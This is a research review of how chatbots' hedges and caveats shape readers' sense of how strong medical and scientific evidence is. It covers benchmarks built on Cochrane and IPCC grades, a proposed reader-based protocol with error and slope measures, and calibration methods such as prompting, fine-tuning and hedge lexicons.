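Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if people who have read its answers make calibrated forecasts on related questions. In their tests, a person or a model acting as a reader saw a paragraph and then assigned probabilities to the possible answers to a question. The researchers told readers to ignore anything they already knew, and then calculated the readers' calibration error.

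They also used such forecasts to train a small version of Llama 2. Each paragraph earned a reward of log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a simulated reader gave to the right answer. The reward is −0.22 if that probability is 80% and −1.61 if it is 20%. The trained model wrote sentences such as "I estimate with 75% confidence that he has worked as a chief designer". Its readers were much better calibrated than those of a version trained only to be accurate, and the model's accuracy was similar or better.

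This measure includes the reader but still compares the reader's forecast with the outcome. Suppose one small trial supports a sleep supplement, and assessors put the chance that it works at 40%. If the supplement turns out to work, an answer that leads readers to say 90% will earn a higher reward than one that leads them to say 40%. Over many claims with equally weak evidence, if 40% turned out to be true, the best forecast would be 40%. The method can therefore work where the outcomes are known, but for most open questions in medicine they aren't known yet.

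A reader can also make a correct forecast while misunderstanding the evidence. Two readers may both put a claim at 50%, one believing that large trials disagree and the other that nobody has studied it.

Averaging how confident an answer sounds to different readers can hide disagreement among them. An answer that every reader takes to mean about 70% is clearer than one that half take to mean 45% and half 95%, though the average is the same. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes an answer's apparent confidence as a distribution over readers. Its score penalises a wrong answer more heavily when readers agree that it sounds confident. But the score still depends on whether the answer is correct, and the paper used model judges instead of human readers.

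In one recent benchmark, researchers controlled the evidence itself. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models up to 16 results from related biology experiments, one at a time. After each result, the model gave the probability that a further experiment, which it couldn't see, supported a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene. The researchers measured each change of belief as

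*w* = log(odds after the result) − log(odds before it)

They call this the "weight of evidence", in an older technical sense that refers to a single result rather than all the evidence on a claim. Moving from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, which is about 3 units on their decibel-like scale.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one about 74–75% of the time. But their probabilities were no more accurate overall than always answering 50%, largely because they were too low. They may have been too low partly because the benchmark's designers made exactly half of the hypotheses true and the models weren't told this. Telling the models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat better calibrated but worse at separating true hypotheses from false ones. The models also revised their probabilities more after each result than the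 outcomes justified. These measurements cover only the models' probabilities, which may differ from what their readers believe.

### Benchmarks built on evidence grades

Cochrane reviews usually give both a conclusion and a grade for the certainty of the evidence, so researchers can use them as an answer key. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 do this.

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions about how treatments compare, giving them the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews. The best model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers 62.4% of the time. Models did better when the evidence was more certain, and worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect". They tended to choose a more definite answer, even when the researchers told them to consider the design of each study.

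Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested models without giving them the studies. On questions from more than 8,500 Cochrane reviews, GPT-5 gave the right answer 67.8% of the time but the right level of evidence quality only 38.8% of the time. Some of these errors may be in the answer key, which GPT-4o extracted from the reviews' abstracts. The researchers checked 100 question-answer pairs and found 86% fully consistent with the source.

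Wang and Chen also had GPT-4o-mini rate the evidence behind American heart guidelines from 1 to 5. The average was about 4.1–4.2 for recommendations that rest on several randomised trials, and 3.6–3.8 for those that rest on limited data or expert opinion. They see this as a sign that the model understands the guidelines' hierarchy. The order is right, but the ratings for the best and worst evidence are only about half a point apart. Someone who saw only the ratings would think nearly all the recommendations had fairly good support.

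Smaller open models did even worse. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), 22 of them graded clinical claims on a four-level scale and did no better than chance. The answer key was rough, though, because over 95% of the 20,611 graded claims came from reports of single trials, which an automatic quality score had sorted into levels.

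*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares models' conclusions with Cochrane reviews fact by fact. In one setting, 84.0% of GPT-5.1's conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. But a long conclusion can contain one wrong detail and still be right about whether a treatment works.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) is the benchmark closest to a measure of distortion. In it, four open models searched the medical literature and answered each of 65 questions three times. The questions came from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. One point of the score depends on whether the answer's wording fits the evidence grade.

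| Certainty of the evidence | Wording that earns the point | Answers that lost the point |
|---|---|---|
| High | A plain statement | 10% |
| Moderate | "Probably" or "likely" | 29% |
| Low | "May" or "might" | 48% |
| Very low | "Very uncertain" | 5% |

Depending on the model, 19–33% of runs lost this point, and 78% of the answers that lost it used wording that was too strong. Most of these overly strong answers had named an acceptable grade. For instance, they called the evidence low-certainty and then stated the effect as a fact. Even when the model had read the review itself, 18% of answers used wording that was too strong.

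Gumus wrote the scoring rules alone, and no doctor has reviewed the results yet. An AI model also labeled which answers were too strong. Over the whole study, nearly half of those answers (92 of 202) plainly said that a treatment made little or no difference, and some doctors might accept those answers. However, a second AI judge produced almost the same rate of lost points, 27.7% compared with 26.3%.

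The benchmark doesn't involve readers, so an answer could earn the point and still mislead them. Few people know that Cochrane uses "may" for low-certainty evidence, and readers often misjudge probability words even with a glossary at hand.

### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a new proposal that adds readers to this kind of benchmark. Nobody appears to have run it.

1. **Choose the claims.** Take claims whose evidence experts have already graded, from very weak to very strong, and fix the wording of each. Cochrane reviews and IPCC reports are good sources, and surveys of experts can cover fields without formal grades.
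2. **Find the warranted strength.** Ask at least five assessors to read the full review of the evidence and answer the same two questions as the readers in step 4.
3. **Collect ordinary answers.** Ask the model about each claim several times, in the words a member of the public might use, without mentioning confidence or caveats.
4. **Ask readers.** Give each reader one answer per claim, then ask "How likely is it that this claim is true?" and "How good is the evidence on this question?", each on a scale from 0 to 100. A separate group answers both questions without seeing the model's answer.
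5. **Compare.** For each question, subtract the assessors' average rating from the readers'.

IPCC reports are a large source of claims graded by confidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) describes a dataset of these claims, each labeled with the IPCC's confidence on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". But the final reports omit most "very low confidence" statements, so a study would need to find the weakest claims elsewhere. Otherwise, it would miss the claims that models are most likely to overstate.

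Zyskind found that rewording a question can change how plainly a model answers it, so step 3 should use several natural phrasings, ideally from real users.

Step 4 needs separate questions about likelihood and evidence because excellent evidence can show that a claim is improbable. Assessors would put the likelihood that MMR causes autism close to 0 but rate the evidence highly. A single question about "strength" would leave readers to guess which was meant. Models also seem to handle the two differently. In the test with simulated forecasts, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models were much worse at describing how uncertain a forecast was than how likely the event was.

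The response scale must also stay the same. Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026), in *CalBrief*, asked three models to label the support for 96 research conclusions as "moderate" or "weak". When they added the options "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence", the models chose them so often that their average score fell from 0.53 to 0.22. The models looked far more cautious, even though the evidence was the same. When the two new labels were treated as "weak", Claude Sonnet scored higher than it had with the original two labels, but GPT-4o and Gemini Flash did not. People may also react to extra options, which is a reason to prefer a 0–100 scale for both readers and assessors.

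### Three numbers

Let *W*ᵢ be the warranted strength of claim *i* and *I*ᵢ the average inferred strength, both divided by 100. For *n* claims, the protocol gives three results:

mean signed error = (1/*n*) × Σ (*I*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ)

mean absolute error = (1/*n*) × Σ |*I*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ|

slope = Σ (*W*ᵢ − mean *W*)(*I*ᵢ − mean *I*) / Σ (*W*ᵢ − mean *W*)²

The signed error shows whether answers make evidence look too strong or too weak on average. The absolute error shows how far off they are, regardless of direction. The slope shows how much of a real difference in evidence readers perceive. It is 1 if they perceive the full difference and 0 if strong and weak claims look the same to them.

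In this invented example, two chatbots answer questions about the same three claims:

| | Warranted strength | Inferred strength, chatbot A | Error, A | Inferred strength, chatbot B | Error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claim | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.25 | 0.79 | −0.16 |
| Middling claim | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| Weak claim | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Mean signed error | | | −0.01 | | −0.16 |
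| Mean absolute error | | | 0.16 | | 0.16 |
| Slope | | 0.31 | | 1.00 | |

Chatbot A's readers see a 65-point difference between the strongest and weakest claims as only 20 points. They underrate claims above about 0.60 and overrate claims below it, so the errors cancel out and the signed error is close to zero. Chatbot B makes all evidence look weaker, but its readers can still tell which claims have the most support. The absolute error is the same for both chatbots, so only the slope shows that A understates the differences between claims.

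A slope below 1 doesn't always mean the chatbot is at fault. In the earlier example of the careful expert, a perfectly rational reader rated strong claims at 68 and weak ones at 32, when the full difference was 100 points. The slope was only 0.36 because a caveat that is either present or absent can't convey much. The chatbot in the same example has a slope of 0.03. The fairest comparison is therefore with experts' answers to the same questions, written at a similar length.

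Igoe and colleagues also report a slope, but they reverse the variables and measure how much the outcomes change for each unit of change in a model's belief. A value below 1 therefore means that the model reacts too strongly, whereas in the protocol it means that readers see too little difference.

To detect uneven hedging, researchers can compare equally supported claims from different topics, such as those about the painkiller and the cannabis-based medicine. The assessors' ratings of the claims should match on both questions. Matching published grades aren't enough, as Cochrane's identical grades for MMR and autism and for MMR and bowel disease showed. With many topics, researchers could instead check whether readers' ratings for one topic lie mostly above or below the line fitted to all the claims.

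### Removing and adding caveats

The three numbers measure the distortion but don't identify the words that cause it. To find those words, researchers can delete one caveat at a time and show each version to new readers. In the first invented example about MMR, readers rated the evidence at 70 with the balancing clause and 95 without it, so the clause lowered the rating by 25 points. Assessors had rated the evidence at 97, so the answer is better without the clause.

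Deletion also shortens the text, and readers tend to trust longer answers more. The remedy is to make a second version that keeps the caveat but loses a neutral sentence of about the same length. Then:

effect of the caveat = *I*(without the neutral sentence) − *I*(without the caveat)

If readers rate the version without the neutral sentence at 69, the effect is 69 − 95 = −26. The two versions are equally long, so length can't explain the difference.

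Deleting one caveat at a time can miss the effect of repetition. If three caveats in an answer express the same doubt, deleting any one of them may not change the rating, although together they may lower it a lot. Researchers should therefore also delete such caveats as a group.

Deletion can't find a caveat that the model left out, so researchers also need to test the effect of adding missing caveats. In the sleep supplement example, assessors rated the evidence at 30 and readers rated it at 65. Suppose researchers add "The only trial had 40 participants" to the answer and the readers' rating falls to 35. The missing sentence then accounts for 30 of the 35 points of distortion. The assessors can supply such sentences by listing each claim's main limitations before they see any of the model's answers.

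These tests need many readers to detect small effects. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the usual 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect on a single claim requires about 390 readers per version. A 20-point effect requires about 25. Routine disclaimers probably have small effects, so researchers would have to combine results from many claims to measure them.

### Objections

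The most serious objection is that evidence grades are not probabilities. A high grade means the estimate is unlikely to change much, but sometimes it does. Tayebi Arasteh's dataset includes 395 once-standard medical practices that a later trial overturned, and he labels nearly all of them as having had strong evidence. He chose them because they were overturned, so they show that well-supported practices can be overturned but not how often.

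Converting grades directly into numbers would also make the results arbitrary. Suppose the three claims in the example have high, moderate and low grades. If those grades count as 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30, chatbot A has a slope of 0.31 and a signed error of −0.01. If they count as 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60, which is just as defensible, the same reader ratings give a slope of 0.67 and a signed error of −0.14. The protocol therefore uses grades only to choose the claims, and assessors rate those claims on the readers' scale.

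If there is no money for assessors, readers can choose a grade themselves, and the study can score how far their grades are from the published one. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) does this with models that rate climate findings. It uses the ranked probability score, which penalises an answer two levels off more than an answer one level off, without assigning a number to each level.

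In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts who read the same cancer research generally named different but complementary limitations. A list of missing caveats should therefore combine the views of several assessors. When assessors give different ratings, researchers can measure the distortion from the nearer end of the range. If the range is 0.50 to 0.70, a reader average of 0.45 has a distortion of −0.05.

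Disagreement also makes the slope look flatter than it is, because random errors in *W* weaken its apparent link with *I*:

observed slope ≈ true slope × variance of *W* / (variance of *W* + variance of the error)

Suppose the true strengths have a standard deviation of 0.27, about the same as in the example, and five assessors' ratings of each claim have a standard deviation of 0.20. The average of the five ratings then has a standard error of about 0.09, and a true slope of 1 would appear as 0.90. This effect is too small to explain a slope of 0.31. With a single assessor, a true slope of 1 would appear as about 0.65, so it is worth using a panel.

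Readers' existing beliefs also make distortion harder to measure. A chatbot shouldn't be blamed for an error that people made before reading anything, like the one in the climate experiment by Cook and colleagues. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they knew, but real users don't do this, and people may not be able to. Comparing readers with the group that sees no answer works better. Suppose that group rates the evidence on MMR at 60, readers of the balanced answer rate it at 70, and readers of the plain answer rate it at 95. The balanced answer helped by 10 points, but it would have helped by another 25 without the balancing clause. Researchers should also report results separately for people who initially trusted vaccines and those who distrusted them, since an average could hide opposite reactions.

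Model judges would be much cheaper than people, and they do well on some tasks. Yona and colleagues' judge broadly matched a survey of people on phrases such as "highly likely", and the simulated readers in Band and colleagues' study gave results close to people's on trivia questions. But neither study tested balancing clauses or routine disclaimers, and model judges' results can differ sharply on less familiar tasks. When Gumus gave two model judges the same instructions for penalising irrelevant sources, one penalised 1% of a set of answers and the other penalised 43%.

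An AI judge that has already learned that MMR doesn't cause autism may also rate the evidence as strong regardless of what the answer contains. Its average rating could still match people's by chance, so a better check is whether the same edits change both ratings by similar amounts. If deleting the *Lancet* clause raises people's ratings by 25 points and the judge's by 3, the judge isn't responding to the clause as people do. Until a judge passes this test for each kind of caveat, people should supply the ratings, though researchers could use the judge to choose which sentences to test.

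## Methods for matching caveats to evidence

To correct a misleading caveat, a writer needs to know how strong the evidence is. Medical reviewers learn this from a formal assessment, while most methods for language models rely on the model's confidence.

| Method | What the wording follows | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard phrases | The assessors' grade and the size of the effect | A finished review of the evidence |
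| Prompting | The model's confidence | A written instruction |
| Fine-tuning | The model's confidence | The model's own answers to thousands of questions |
| Hedges from a lexicon | The estimated chance that the answer is right | Questions with known answers, and a list of hedges with their apparent strength |
| Deleting caveats | Nothing | A way to spot caveats |

### Standard phrases from medicine

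Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, give reviewers set phrases for each combination of effect size and certainty. A reviewer picks the GRADE level, judges how large the effect is, and takes the wording from a table. These are some of the phrases for a treatment that reduces something:

| Certainty | Large effect | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Trivial or no effect |
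|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | results in a large reduction | reduces | reduces slightly | results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | probably results in a large reduction | probably reduces | probably reduces slightly | probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | may result in a large reduction | may reduce | may reduce slightly | may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | the evidence is very uncertain | the same | the same | the same |

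In one review, people were 1.94 times as likely to have cataract surgery when it was free, but the certainty of the evidence was low. The table uses the wording "may increase". Santesso and colleagues point out that without "may", readers could think the increase was established.

Reviewers should judge the size of an effect in absolute terms. A treatment that cuts hip fractures by 16% prevents about 3 fractures per 1,000 people if 20 of them would otherwise have had one, but 32 if 200 of them would have. Most people would call the first effect small and the second moderate to large.

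The guidance also replaced "we are uncertain" with "the evidence is very uncertain", because commenters on a draft thought readers could misunderstand the original wording. A chatbot has even more reason to avoid "we are uncertain", because the uncertainty could be the model's or the science's.

The phrases can still give a one-sided picture. In another example, a treatment raises quality of life by 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, and a change of 1 point matters to patients. If certainty is low, the standard sentence says that the treatment "may increase quality of life". The interval also includes a decrease large enough to matter, but the sentence mentions only the increase.

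Cochrane graded the evidence on MMR and autism as moderate, which would translate to "probably does not increase autism". That wording may suit one review of two studies, but it is too weak for all the evidence together. Cochrane's reviewers left out the "probably".

A lookup table could still prevent some errors. In Gumus's benchmark, most of the answers that were too strong gave an acceptable grade but didn't match their wording to it. But most questions people ask a chatbot have no published grade. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of reviews, uses the standard phrases only for graded evidence and otherwise reports just the statistical difference. A model could grade the evidence itself, but GPT-5 usually chose the wrong level in Wang and Chen's test. A fixed phrase based on a wrong grade would misstate the evidence too, as with answers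 rebuilt from a model's verdict.

### Whether readers understand the phrases

Santesso and colleagues asked 110 people, mostly specialists in review methods, whether the phrases were acceptable, but didn't test whether readers understood them. "Suggests" remains an option for low-certainty evidence even though 57% rejected it.

In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) tested understanding in randomised trials with 995 people in the United States and Norway. Participants read about a study of whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. Some versions described the certainty in GRADE's terms, some used plainer words such as "not very confident", and some didn't describe it. Participants were asked how sure we can be, and the right answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure".

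| Description of the certainty | Right answers, United States | Right answers, Norway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE's terms | 33% | 42% |
| Plainer words | 37% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that plain language helped and that the effect of GRADE's terms was unclear. The two did about equally well in the United States, however, so this doesn't establish that plain language is better than GRADE's terms. The version without a description also said that glasses "probably" don't cause important harm, so the trials didn't compare the standard phrases about harms with a text that had none. *Core GRADE 6*, a guide to tables of findings, recommends giving both a certainty rating and a plain-language summary.

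Adding a margin of error to the plain version lowered the share of right answers to 28% in the United States and 37% in Norway, because more people chose "very unsure". The effect of glasses was small, so a margin of error might lower the share less for a stronger finding.

Doctors misread some standard wording too. Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-informed language*, asked 1,620 doctors and medical students in German-speaking countries to rank three statements about a drug. Some journal editors recommend "is associated with" for studies that didn't assign treatments at random, but only 48.5% of respondents thought it expressed weaker evidence than "causes", compared with 87.3% for "could". If a model uses "is associated with" as a caveat, about half of its readers may therefore miss the warning, even if they are experts.

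### Prompting a model to express its confidence

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tried to make models sound as sure as they are by changing only the models' instructions. Without special instructions, the 16 models they tested scored around 0.5 or lower for faithfulness, no better than a model that always sounds certain.

Their method has three steps:

1. Give a strong model a "master prompt" that asks it to write instructions about metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking.
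2. Have it describe an assistant that is good at this, with examples of phrases for different levels of certainty.
3. Put the resulting instructions in front of every conversation with the model that needs to improve.

On trivia questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with a simple request to express uncertainty and 0.75 with the new instructions. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.53 to about 0.73. Accuracy stayed roughly the same, and human raters preferred the new answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

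The researchers call the metacognitive part crucial, but their results suggest it matters less than the example phrases. With the phrases alone, GPT-4o-mini scored about 0.69 and Llama about 0.68. Across the four models in that test, the phrases accounted for roughly half to three-quarters of the improvement.

Liu and colleagues also tried two methods designed to match a model's confidence to its accuracy. These lowered the faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29, so improving calibration can make the wording a worse guide to the model's internal confidence.

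### Fine-tuning on the model's own answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained the habit into the model, without an answer key:

1. Ask the model each of 5,654 trivia questions ten times.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. Look up a hedge for that share, such as "possible" for 40–55% or "very likely" for 80–90%.
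4. Work the hedge into the answer, or add it at the end.
5. Fine-tune the model on the hedged answers.

OLMo2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, scored 0.52 on faithfulness before this training, 0.58 when simply asked to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after the training. The trained model did almost as well on two sets of questions from other sources. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in *MetaFaith*, because the two teams used different judges.

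In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) trained models on hedges based on the models' own confidence, aiming for calibration rather than faithfulness.

A serious problem with Eikema and colleagues' method is the wording at the bottom of their scale. If at most 10% of the other answers agree, the hedge is "impossible". About a third of the trained model's answers to the test questions used that word, and another fifth used "almost impossible". Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the model sometimes replied that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell did. The model's answers varied, which shows that it couldn't reliably name the director. "I don't know who directed it" would have been accurate, but the reply it gave would make a reader think there was evidence against Michell.

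The accuracy test only checks whether the right name appears, so it would count an answer as correct even if the answer called the right director "impossible". Accuracy on this test fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

### Choosing hedges from a lexicon

Yeh and colleagues' method, retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration, replaces the hedges in a finished answer. It relies on a lexicon that lists how confident each hedge sounds. To build the lexicon, they had a model write up to 20 sentences with each hedge, based on neutral statements such as "The restaurant serves delicious food". Three small models then rated every sentence three times, guided by human ratings of some common hedges. The lexicon records the spread of the ratings as well as the average, so it shows which hedges readers are likely to disagree about.

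The method then works as follows:

1. Estimate the model's confidence, for instance by asking a question 20 times and finding the share of answers with the most common meaning.
2. Correct this estimate using questions with known answers.
3. Find the five hedges in the lexicon that best fit the corrected confidence.
4. Have a model rewrite the answer with those hedges as a guide.

If μ is the average confidence, the correction is

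μ(new) = σ(*w* × log(μ/(1 − μ)) + *b*)

where σ is the same function as in reward modelling, and *w* and *b* come from the questions with known answers. With invented values of *w* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.6, a confidence of 90% becomes 76%, so a model that is usually too sure gets a weaker hedge.

The method in step 1 reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45–59% on three sets of questions, and it also reduced the error when the correction came from a different set. Rewriting without the lexicon worked less well. The same three models rated the hedges and judged the rewritten answers, so the improvement may partly reflect tendencies they share, although their ratings correlate well with people's on a separate set of statements (0.85).

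### When confidence and evidence differ

None of these three methods checks the evidence itself. If a model had learned from adverts to say consistently that the sleep supplement works, prompting and fine-tuning would tend to produce a firm statement. The lexicon method might soften the statement, but it applies the same correction to every answer with the same confidence, so an equally consistent answer about MMR would get much the same hedge.

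The methods help match caveats to evidence only if the model's assessment of the evidence is accurate and its confidence reflects that assessment. Removing a reward model's penalty for hedging has the same limit.

A better system might combine the medical and machine methods. Assessors, or a model that does well on published grades, would rate the strength of the evidence, and the lexicon would supply a hedge that readers take to mean that strength. A numerical range beside the hedge could make it clearer still. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and it would choose only the strength of a hedge, so it couldn't add a specific caveat such as "the only trial had 40 participants".

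### A rewritten answer about MMR

Hart and colleagues distinguish between describing a source of uncertainty and saying which way, or how far, it could change the result. A useful caveat does both, and also makes clear which claim it applies to. The answer with the balancing clause could become:

> No, the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Studies of more than a million children found no link, and experts overwhelmingly agree. A 1998 paper proposed a link, but it is no reason for doubt. It described only 12 children, with no proper comparison group, and the journal later retracted it. The large studies were observational, which makes their figures less exact but doesn't suggest a link. Your paediatrician can check whether an allergy or illness affects when your child should have the vaccine.

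| Caveat | Source | Scope | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1998 paper | A retracted report without a proper comparison group | The proposed link with autism | None |
| Observational studies | Differences between families that can affect both vaccination and diagnosis | The exact figures in the large studies | The figures are less precise, but the answer is still no |
| The paediatrician | The child's own health | Whether and when to vaccinate this child | None |

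"Every child is different" is gone, and the advice to see a paediatrician now has a clear purpose.

Most parents need only the first two sentences. The rest is for someone who has heard of the 1998 paper or asks about weaknesses in the research. Even well-explained caveats may have a drawback. Holst and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which people who read about three sources of uncertainty, rather than two, tended to think a drug worked less well. Nobody has tested the rewritten answer on readers.

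### Why deleting caveats is not enough

Deleting caveats is easy and would improve the original MMR answer, but it removes accurate caveats along with empty ones. The table shows this method applied to the two invented examples, MMR and the sleep supplement, using the readers' earlier ratings.

| What the chatbot does | MMR (assessors: 97) | Supplement (assessors: 30) | Mean absolute error | Slope |
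|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every caveat | 70 | 35 | 16 | 0.52 |
| Deletes every caveat | 95 | 65 | 18.5 | 0.45 |
| Deletes only the empty one | 95 | 35 | 3.5 | 0.90 |

Deleting both caveats corrects the answer about MMR but makes the supplement look far better supported than it is. Overall, readers end up slightly worse off than if the chatbot had kept both.

If an answer leaves out a limitation of the evidence, readers are unlikely to supply it themselves. Holst and colleagues describe earlier trials in which people tended to assume that evidence was high-quality when the text didn't mention its quality.

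Real caveats are just as mixed. Two PhD students checked 60 added qualifications in research papers, and deleting them all would have removed the 16 that both students found warranted. Deletion also doesn't help answers that already lack important limits, such as the answers about cancer drugs.

A better rule would be to delete a caveat only if the model can't give its source, scope and effect. The source would have to appear in the research the model has read, because models can make up reasons for doubt.

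### General warnings worth keeping

A model can attach a specific caveat only to a problem it has noticed, and Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. A general warning covers unnoticed mistakes because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Liu and colleagues also caution designers against assuming that better wording has solved people's overreliance on AI.

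A general warning should be about the chatbot, for example "This assistant can be wrong even when it sounds sure." People would be less likely to mistake it for doubt about vaccines if it appeared next to the box where they type instead of at the end of an answer about vaccines. Regular users may stop noticing it there, so it can't replace specific caveats.

The answer itself should also include some general advice when a mistake could be dangerous. Someone who asks how much of a medicine to give a baby should hear that the figure could be wrong and that they need to check it with a pharmacist, even if the evidence for the medicine is excellent.
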